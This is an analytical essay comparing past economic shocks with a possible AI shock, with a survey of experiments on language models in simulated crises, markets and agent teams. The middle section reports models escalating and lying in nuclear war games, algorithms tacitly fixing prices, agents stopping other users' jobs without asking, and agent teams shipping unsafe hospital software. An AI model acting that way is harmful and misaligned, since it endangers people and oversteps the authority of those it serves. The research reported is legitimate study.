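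Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how discontented their labourers were. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, unless wheat parishes had some other new grievance in 1830, such as a worse harvest.

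The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives more than six extra riots per machine. Parishes averaged 0.06 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so by that estimate machines would have caused about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the total that occurred.

Alternative work seems to have greatly weakened the link between machines and riots. The link was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could leave for a factory job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families once kept a cow. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, and on an LSE blog they recommend safety nets and alternative jobs over restrictions on technology.

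The Captain Swing riots broke out in England in 1830, 44 years after the threshing machine was invented, so slow diffusion did not prevent them. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The state survived easily, but an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017) found that affected areas adopted and patented less new technology for decades.

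### The China shock

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010 and then levelled off. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the American loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. That is only about 0.2% of American jobs a year, but the losses were concentrated in places that made goods such as furniture and textiles.

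The researchers compared local labour markets that faced different amounts of Chinese competition, and used government records to follow individual workers until 2019. For each standard deviation of extra exposure (a measure of how much places typically differed), an area lost about one in seven of its manufacturing workers. By 2013, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had made up for the number lost. But the share of people in work was still depressed in 2019, and most of the growth was in badly paid jobs.

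*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, so the number of jobs in a town didn't show how its existing workers had fared. Most of the existing manufacturing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with smaller pay rises than similar workers elsewhere. They also became less likely to move away, although economists had expected the opposite. By 2019, only those who had started in the best-paid third had roughly caught up.

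*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that government benefits offset very little of the lost income. Places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries suffered more. These studies compare exposed places with others, so they cannot show that the United States lost overall, and trade models suggest that it gained slightly. Despite Europe's larger welfare states, exposed workers in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom also had slower earnings growth, according to studies cited in *Places versus People*, though benefits may have made up more of the difference there.

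*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that in American elections from 2000 to 2016, districts exposed to import competition became more likely to elect Republicans, especially very conservative ones. Exposed counties with white majorities moved towards conservative Republicans, while those without moved towards liberal Democrats, so moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Exposure had only a small effect on the Republicans' total share of the congressional vote, but they gained seats because they gained votes in competitive districts. A modest economic shock can therefore change who governs without changing many votes.

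Autor and his co-authors call their evidence of this realignment "strong though not definitive". They also cite research that found more support for Brexit in British regions exposed to Chinese trade, and for the far right in similarly exposed parts of France and Germany. Voters are entitled to change their representatives, so none of this is destabilisation in itself, but it does show that people can remain angry about a shock long after it has stopped growing.

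### The financial crisis of 2008

Losses on American mortgages began to disrupt credit markets in 2007, but in mid-2008 the damage still looked fairly mild, according to *Over the Cliff*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. On 15 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The next day the insurer AIG collapsed, and investors rushed to withdraw from the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund.

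Savers treated money market funds almost like bank accounts, but one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, had lent money to Lehman Brothers before the bank failed in 2008. Investors in other funds couldn't easily tell who else held bad debts, so they pulled out of sound funds too. Companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans then had trouble borrowing, even if they had nothing to do with mortgages.

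Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis* describes two ways the crisis caused a recession. Homeowners became poorer and could borrow less against their houses, so they spent less. Meanwhile, a run on lenders of all kinds cut off credit. Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, concludes that the run was the main reason the recession was so severe. Bernanke has a stake in this finding, because he chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, during the crisis and argues that the finding helps to justify the financial rescue.

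Bruegel's *Financial panic and the Great Recession* describes a debate over whether the panic or the housing bust did more harm to the economy. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out that markets calmed down in 2009 while the economy stayed weak for years, which suggests that the housing bust caused most of the damage. The dispute matters for AI because a central bank can stop a panic within weeks but cannot quickly replace lost wealth or occupations.

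In a 2012 speech that ForexLive reposted, Bernanke described several measures that helped end the panic. After finance ministers and central bankers from seven large economies met on 10 October 2008, governments supported their most important banks. The Federal Reserve agreed to swap currencies with 14 other central banks so that they could lend out dollars. In spring 2009 it published the results of stress tests of large American banks, which let investors see which banks were sound. The tested banks raised $120 billion from private investors over the following months.

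The recovery took much longer. American unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009 and did not return to 5% until 2015. The 2021 study of the China shock also found that the places the recession hit hardest still had a smaller share of people in work ten years after it officially ended.

The Great Depression was far worse. *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations* (Bernanke, 2022) argues that financial distress and disrupted credit were important causes of both slumps. In the 1930s the American authorities let thousands of banks fail, and unemployment reached about 25%. The two crises differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the response can matter as much as the original loss.

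### The Covid-19 pandemic

Covid-19 reached most of the world within about three months. By April 2020, schools had closed for about 1.6 billion pupils, according to UNESCO, and American unemployment had risen from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months. The virus spread through travel and personal contact, and the closures and lost spending that followed spread the economic damage.

Governments absorbed much of this by paying people who could not work. The US Congress approved roughly $5 trillion in relief. Britain paid up to 80% of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, supporting 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. The Federal Reserve took only days to reopen its currency swaps with the same 14 central banks as in 2008, because the arrangements already existed on paper. Many office staff worked from home. Regulators approved the first vaccines less than a year after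 scientists published the virus's genome.

American unemployment rose sharply at the start of the pandemic but was back at 3.5% by July 2022. One reason for this quick recovery is that nearly four in five unemployed Americans in April 2020 expected their employers to call them back. Businesses still had workers and customers to return to, and needed only money and time until they could reopen. An accountant who loses a job to an AI system has little reason to expect to be rehired.

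The COVID-19 pandemic still did great harm. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without it. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, or a fiftieth of Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. Children lost months of schooling. Poorer countries could not borrow as freely as richer ones and waited longer for vaccines. Relief spending probably also contributed to the inflation that followed, though economists disagree about how much.

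### The four cases compared

| Case | Speed of arrival | How it spread | What absorbed it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British mechanisation | Decades | Machines replaced workers in one trade after another | New industries, eventually | About two generations for average wages; handloom weavers' pay never recovered |
| China shock | About ten years | Cheap imports undercut factories in particular places | Service jobs, mostly for other people | About 13 years for the number of jobs; most existing workers had not recovered by 2019 |
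| 2008 crisis | About a year, then days | Investors fled anyone who might hold bad debts | Central bank lending, government support, new bank capital | Months for the panic; six years for US unemployment to fall from 10% to 5% |
| Covid-19 | Weeks | Infection, closures, lost spending | Government payments, central banks, remote work, vaccines | Just over two years for US unemployment; deaths were permanent |

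Covid was the fastest of these shocks and had the quickest economic recovery, which suggests that speed alone does not make a shock dangerous. Two other differences seem to have mattered more. After Covid, people could mostly return to their old jobs, whereas weavers and furniture workers could not. Governments also replaced a large part of the income people lost in 2020, but very little of what they lost in the China shock. Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially when the measures of recovery differ, but they suggest asking whether the old arrangement can come back after an AI shock and who will pay people in the meantime.

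### How far the analogy holds

Job losses from AI would be more like those from mechanisation or the China shock than those from Covid, because the technology that replaced the workers would remain in use. The losses could also happen much faster. If AI displaced 1% of workers a year, that would be about five times the pace of the China shock, which local economies took more than a decade to absorb.

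AI may also affect more occupations at once than earlier shocks did. The China shock was so harmful partly because it was concentrated in certain places, and an AI shock that affected offices everywhere might not ruin any single town. But displaced workers would have fewer other occupations to move into. Spinners could become weavers, and farm labourers near Manchester could find other work. If AI can do the jobs that displaced workers would normally take, the weavers' experience is the better guide. A new boom in work that people still do better than AI would make the spinners' experience more relevant, and nobody has shown that such a boom is impossible.

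Modern societies are far richer than Britain was in 1830 and have welfare states, which is a strong reason to expect less misery. But wealth alone is not enough. The United States was very rich when it did little for its furniture workers. Congress acted much faster in 2020, when almost every district was in trouble and few people blamed the unemployed for losing their jobs. A sudden, widespread AI shock might therefore attract more help than a slow one that ruins a few occupations at a time. But Britain's furlough scheme lasted only 18 months, and a government facing permanent displacement would have to keep paying people or find something else for them to do.

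Technology can also help with the response, as video calls and vaccines did in 2020. AI might help officials process claims or find suitable jobs for displaced workers. But Acemoglu and Johnson describe how weavers became poorer even as spinning and weaving became vastly more productive. They think workers will share the gains from AI only if it creates new tasks for people and workers have enough bargaining power.

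The four cases are least useful for understanding war. None involved a sudden change in the military balance between great powers, so a good record of recovering from recessions is not evidence that states would handle such a change peacefully.

### The shocks that left no record

Civilisation has survived every shock in recorded history. If one had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to count it, so this record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

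Suppose a certain kind of shock has happened four times, each with the same probability of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all four was 96% if that probability was 1%, and 24% if it was 30%. Someone watching from another planet could treat four survivals as fairly good evidence for the lower probability. But people on Earth would see four survivals in either case, because otherwise they would not be there to look. On this argument, they cannot use the record to work out which probability is right. Philosophers dispute its strength, since the fact that anyone exists to ask may itself be evidence that the risk was low.

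The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave plenty of survivors to record them, as even one that killed a tenth of humanity would. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, and historians can study what happened to its courts, towns and wages. They can also study political orders that collapsed, such as Germany's Weimar Republic after the Depression. Far-right movements did better in European countries where the Depression lasted longer, according to research that Autor and his co-authors cite in their election study. Weimar therefore belongs alongside the four cases here as evidence on whether an economic shock can destroy a democracy.

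The evidence is also biased because the best-measured shocks tend to be those that institutions handled reasonably well. A state that falls apart usually stops collecting data. Caprettini and Voth could study 9,674 parishes because British newspapers, courts and census-takers kept working throughout the riots.

A list of famous shocks leaves out many of the mildest cases as well as the very worst. Shocks that institutions absorb easily attract little attention. Few people outside economic history, for example, remember how smoothly the spinners moved into weaving.

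Near misses help with both problems because they show how much capacity was left. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve could still lend, and Congress could still vote for a rescue. The House of Representatives had rejected the first version of the bill on 29 September, but it passed a revised version four days later. The outcome might have been very different if Congress had moved more slowly or a second emergency had occurred that week.

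## Experiments with AI systems in simulated crises, markets and shared settings

Bankers, officials and members of Congress made the decisions that spread or contained the panic of 2008. If AI systems make or shape more of these decisions in future, past crises will be a poorer guide to future ones. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of simulated countries, bank deposits and shared budgets. Simulations let researchers rerun the same crisis with one detail changed, which historians cannot do.

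### Nuclear crises

In an early experiment from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another early experiment that year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same imaginary conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

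*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) staged much longer crises. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

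Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and they typically escalated in return. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action that a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, but most did far less damage. These two were disastrous because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far.

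GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, largely because it held back while they escalated. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, sometimes by launching a nuclear attack on the last turn. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects, and twelve games is a small sample. If the six wins had been distributed at random among the twelve games, there would have been a 3% chance that all six fell in games with a deadline.

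Payne also reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. This is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it seems, because the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and the models' training data presumably included the theory. Every game also ended with a winner, so the players had little reason to settle.

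### How stable a model's advice is

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) replaced long games with short questions that they could repeat many times. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis, and varied the country and the wording. They asked eight models every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

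The nuclear options made up 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy.

A model's five runs all gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, some runs recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. DeepSeek chose a nuclear option about one time in five. If its choice between nuclear and non-nuclear options had depended only on the question, its five runs would never have mixed the two. If each run had independently had a 20% chance of choosing a nuclear option on every question, the runs would have mixed them on 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or 67%, of the questions.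 The actual figure was 42%, which is closer to the result expected from random choice.

This weakens the idea that each model has a fixed tendency. A model's average over thousands of answers may be reproducible, but it is a poor guide to what the model will recommend in a particular crisis, and a single run cannot reveal that average. A defence ministry that tried a model once and got cautious advice would have learned little about what it would recommend next time. An official who disliked the advice could ask again and might get a different answer.

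The benchmark also casts doubt on the personalities that Payne describes. He calls Claude a calculating hawk and Gemini a madman, based on 13 games each. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. A newer Gemini model gave the most consistent escalation advice of the eight models. The newer versions may explain some of these differences, as may the switch from a long contest to a single question. Models that resembled each other on one subject also often differed on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

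That last result may partly reflect the multiple-choice format. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 23% is more or less belligerent than officials would be, or whether officials would give the same answers a week later.

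### Steady traders and bubbles

Economists have run laboratory markets with people for decades, which makes it easier to compare AI traders with human ones. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested four models on a task that 32 finance professionals had done in an earlier experiment. Each trader received a private clue to an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. In this task, herding means ignoring one's own clue to follow the others.

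The AI traders relied on their own information more often than the professionals did, in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46–51%. Information cascades, in which people disregard their own information and trade on what others have done, appeared in 0–9% of AI decisions and about 20% of human ones. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) also found that AI traders were steadier than people, keeping prices near the asset's true value and producing only weak bubbles.

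The models were less steady under some conditions. When Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit, as a bank surely would, the models followed the crowd more often when doing so was profitable. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational choices. These results also address only part of Danielsson and Uthemann's worry that AI systems would all sell at once after a large shock. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress. Hansen and Lee also did not test whether funds that share a model would sell together.

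Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tried a wider range of models and got less reassuring results. Six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays 3 per period on average and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The market price depends on what the traders expect:

Price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so almost any shared forecast nearly comes true. When people played this game in an earlier experiment, five of six groups produced a bubble, with prices more than five times the true value.

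Of the 15 models, three stayed at or very near 60 and seven made mistakes but never produced a bubble. The other five produced bubbles, four of them every time. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are the most dangerous, because they can extrapolate a trend but, unlike the best models, do not settle on the true value.

The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, yet a bubble formed in about half of 50 runs because the better models adapted to the others. In a separate test, a single Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five bubble-prone traders. It soon stopped forecasting a price of 60, predicted the others' forecasts instead, and followed the trend. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also followed the trend, but its more cautious approach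 earned less and calmed the market slightly.

A market of identical Gemini agents was perfectly calm, while a market of identical bubble-prone agents was never calm. Mixing the models made it hard to predict whether the market would be calm. These results complicate the argument that a variety of models makes markets safer.

How AI traders behave depends on their instructions as well as on the model. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated auctions with 14 models and found that the AI traders, like many human traders, sold their winning shares too readily and expected recent price movements to continue. Prompts that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. A regulator could require prompts that discourage the habits, but a fund that makes money from trends has a reason to write prompts that encourage them.

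AI traders that act alike can make market prices more accurate, but only when they judge value correctly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a market in which prices tracked true value more closely as AI traders with correlated behaviour took a larger share. However, they replaced traders who bought and sold at random, which is a low standard for comparison.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula for n forecasters whose errors all have the same correlation ρ gives:

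Equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and a result of 1.4, ρ is about 0.68, so a bank that consulted all ten would greatly overestimate how well informed it was.

### Bank runs and price-fixing

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether AI depositors would start a bank run. Fifteen depositors had money in a bank that could survive if enough of them left it there. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakened it. They ran the test five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 trials (77%). It failed every time with four of the models and survived every time with DeepSeek. In a similar test, eight AI lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, which defaulted 83% of the time.

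When depositors could form a coalition and bind themselves not to withdraw, the failure rate fell to 26%. Letting the bank pay depositors to stay reduced it only to 46%, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early promises seemed to matter most. Across the bank and loan tests, simulations in which participants committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. But the software enforced every promise, whereas real depositors would need a contract, a court and enough time to use them.

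The failure rates are not forecasts, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank near a tipping point, with no deposit insurance and no central bank. They also did not test people in the same game. Each AI depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew its decision at random. Even if all 15 gave a probability of 5%, there would be a 54% chance of at least one withdrawal in the first round, which might prompt others to withdraw. Agents that had to choose outright might have left their money in the bank.

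Price-fixing is a slower danger that mostly harms customers, but it can also leave a market less able to absorb a shock. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms earned excessive profits by reacting too little to new information, without ever communicating or agreeing to do so. Sometimes each algorithm held back because the others would retaliate if it competed. In other cases, the algorithms had all learned the same bias, which persisted even in efficient markets. In both cases, prices carried less information and trading became harder.

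Collusion among language models seems to be fragile, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient AI sellers kept prices 22% above the level they would charge if each maximized only its immediate profit. With three sellers, the margin was 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Collusion also broke down when a language model faced a different type of learning algorithm. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that AI traders' prices did not fully settle at the competitive level under any of the conditions it tested, and warned against treating every high price as evidence of collusion.

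### One agent for everyone, or one each

Similar AI agents can also crowd one another outside markets. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any driver on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all pick the same road.

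Small artificial differences between AI agents can help a group complete more work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had eight jobs to complete with shared resources. With one model, the groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and 5.1 when all nine received the same number. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

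Agents that act for different people have the further problem that their users want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send messages. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, of urgent cases that the agents handled successfully:

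| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In the group order task, someone almost always told the agent placing the order about the request, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived. In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another.

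Paliskara and colleagues could prevent many of the failures. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the Opus 5 cases that had failed, compared with 46% when they simply reran the cases. With clearer instructions, the Opus 5 clinic team succeeded 95% of the time, which was better than the single agent did without those instructions. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a single agent, but someone has to find the right rule for each setting. Competing banks are unlikely to let one shared agent make their decisions, and rival governments are even less likely to.

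### Everyone's job and nobody's

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of AI agents whose members all had the same goal. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which target to miss.

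A single agent gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team of nine agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing an agent alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of agents will behave.

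Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The manager had given each programmer one part of the software. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. In the sepsis task, these three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task. One reason for caution is that the AI model that classified the agents' behaviour already knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its judgements with quotations.

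Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently. A hospital might disagree that the single agent chose better, since its software cost more to run. Still, the experiment is a clear, small-scale example of harm without a rogue agent. Each programmer did the job the manager had assigned, but none of those jobs included protecting the patients.

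### Where people still decide

Payne's models played presidents, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. An AI system is more likely to advise leaders than to decide for them, and its effect then depends on how officials treat the advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises and officials follow that advice one time in fifty, it leads to a threat in 0.4% of crises. If officials are rushed and follow it half the time, the figure rises to 10%. Neither crisis experiment measured how often officials would follow such advice, and Jensen and colleagues leave that question to future research. Exercises with human players come closer to measuring it.

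Real leaders also have more to lose than a model does, and more ways to end a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, a kind of concession that Payne's models never made. Leaders can stall, consult an ally or send a private message that an experiment's list of options leaves out. But they can also be proud, exhausted or misinformed, so they would not necessarily be safer.

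Markets are even harder to reproduce, because a central bank can lend, an exchange can halt trading, and a fund manager can switch the software off, though perhaps too late. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed AI agents trading together in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026) treats simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about crashes, which seems right. A simulation can show that a chain of events is possible and which change would stop it, but one that starts with a bank close to failure cannot show how often banks will fail.

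The road experiment is one of the few that put people and agents together. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, because the people took the road that the agents avoided. Human traders might likewise buy what AI systems were selling in a crash, or they might assume that the sales were based on information they lacked, and sell too.

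## What financial markets have shown so far

AI could cause a financial crisis in two ways. Trading programs could sell so fast that prices collapse before anyone can step in, or investors could lose confidence in AI companies, on which a growing part of the world economy depends. Either could happen without the other, and both have already happened on a small scale.

### The flash crash of 2010

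The best-documented case of runaway automated selling is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, which happened long before today's AI. American share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it almost second by second. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a market that was already nervous about government debt in Europe.

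The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished in 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, handled partly by hand and with attention to price, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

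High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold much for long, and at 2:41 they began selling too. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster because it was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers.

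In roughly the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter and change their orders. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' staffs also found that buyers came back during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

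The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more contracts after the pause than before it, so its sales alone cannot explain the crash. The shortage of buyers mattered at least as much.

The same shortage was worse in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had switched off automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. As a result, many stopped trading altogether. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes, which dealers post only to satisfy exchange rules, and shares in large companies traded for a penny or for $100,000. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades, and the main indexes closed about 3% down.

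The crash supports Danielsson and Uthemann's view that automated selling can turn a market decline into a crash within minutes. But the programs involved were not intelligent, and a more intelligent one would probably have responded to the falling price by selling more slowly. Prices also recovered quickly because nothing had happened to the companies.

### AI in trading today

Outsiders know much less about how trading firms use AI now, because firms have good reasons to keep their methods secret. The International Monetary Fund, which monitors the world's financial system, looked for indirect signs in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024*. AI featured in 19% of patent applications about algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than half each year from 2020. Investment funds that used AI to pick shares replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed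 funds took more than a year to do so.

Patents show what firms hope to do, and funds that advertise their use of AI are a small part of the market, so neither is good evidence of how AI systems would behave in a panic. The market falls of 2025 and 2026 are also weak evidence, because news about AI companies is enough to explain them, whether or not AI systems did some of the selling.

### A cheap model and a capable one

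On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model at the time. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Investors worried that AI developers would need far fewer expensive chips. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in one day. The S&P 500 fell only 1.5%, and the Dow Jones average of 30 large companies rose slightly.

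Nvidia regained about 9% the next day, and the S&P 500 was back at its earlier level within three weeks. Nvidia took until June, partly because a new round of American tariffs hit all shares in April. The original fear now looks mistaken, since spending on AI has grown greatly. investingLive's *Goldman see AI investment sustainable* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Goldman Sachs put AI investment at less than 1% of American output. The bank's estimate for 2026 is 1.8%.

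In early 2026 investors had nearly the opposite fear, that AI worked too well. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes software companies losing much of their value because customers might use AI instead of buying software. One trigger came at the end of January, when Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude agent do legal and other office work. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16% on 3 February. American software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost roughly $830 billion of value in about a week.

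If AI really will take a software company's customers, a lower share price is correct and should stay low. Whether the losses damaged anyone else is therefore a better test than whether prices recover quickly, and the losses did not cause a wider crisis. In an October IMF article, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) still describe financial markets as resilient.

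These two scares may have been unusually easy for markets to absorb. News that AI is more capable than expected hurts companies that sell software but helps those that sell chips, so an investor who owned both had some protection. News that AI companies cannot make enough money would hurt chipmakers, data centres, AI developers and their lenders at the same time.

### How much depends on AI investment

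The usual measure of AI investment is the spending of the *hyperscalers*, companies such as Microsoft and Google that run the largest data centres. Analysts expect this to reach about $800 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that this figure leaves out private companies and most Asian ones, but includes data centres that American companies build abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Goldman's economists added the missing companies, subtracted what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, and used announced projects to work out where the money went. Their estimate is $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9% of world output, of which $581 billion is in the United States. Some of their assumptions are hard to verify, but two other methods, based on company profits and on official investment and trade data, gave similar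 totals.

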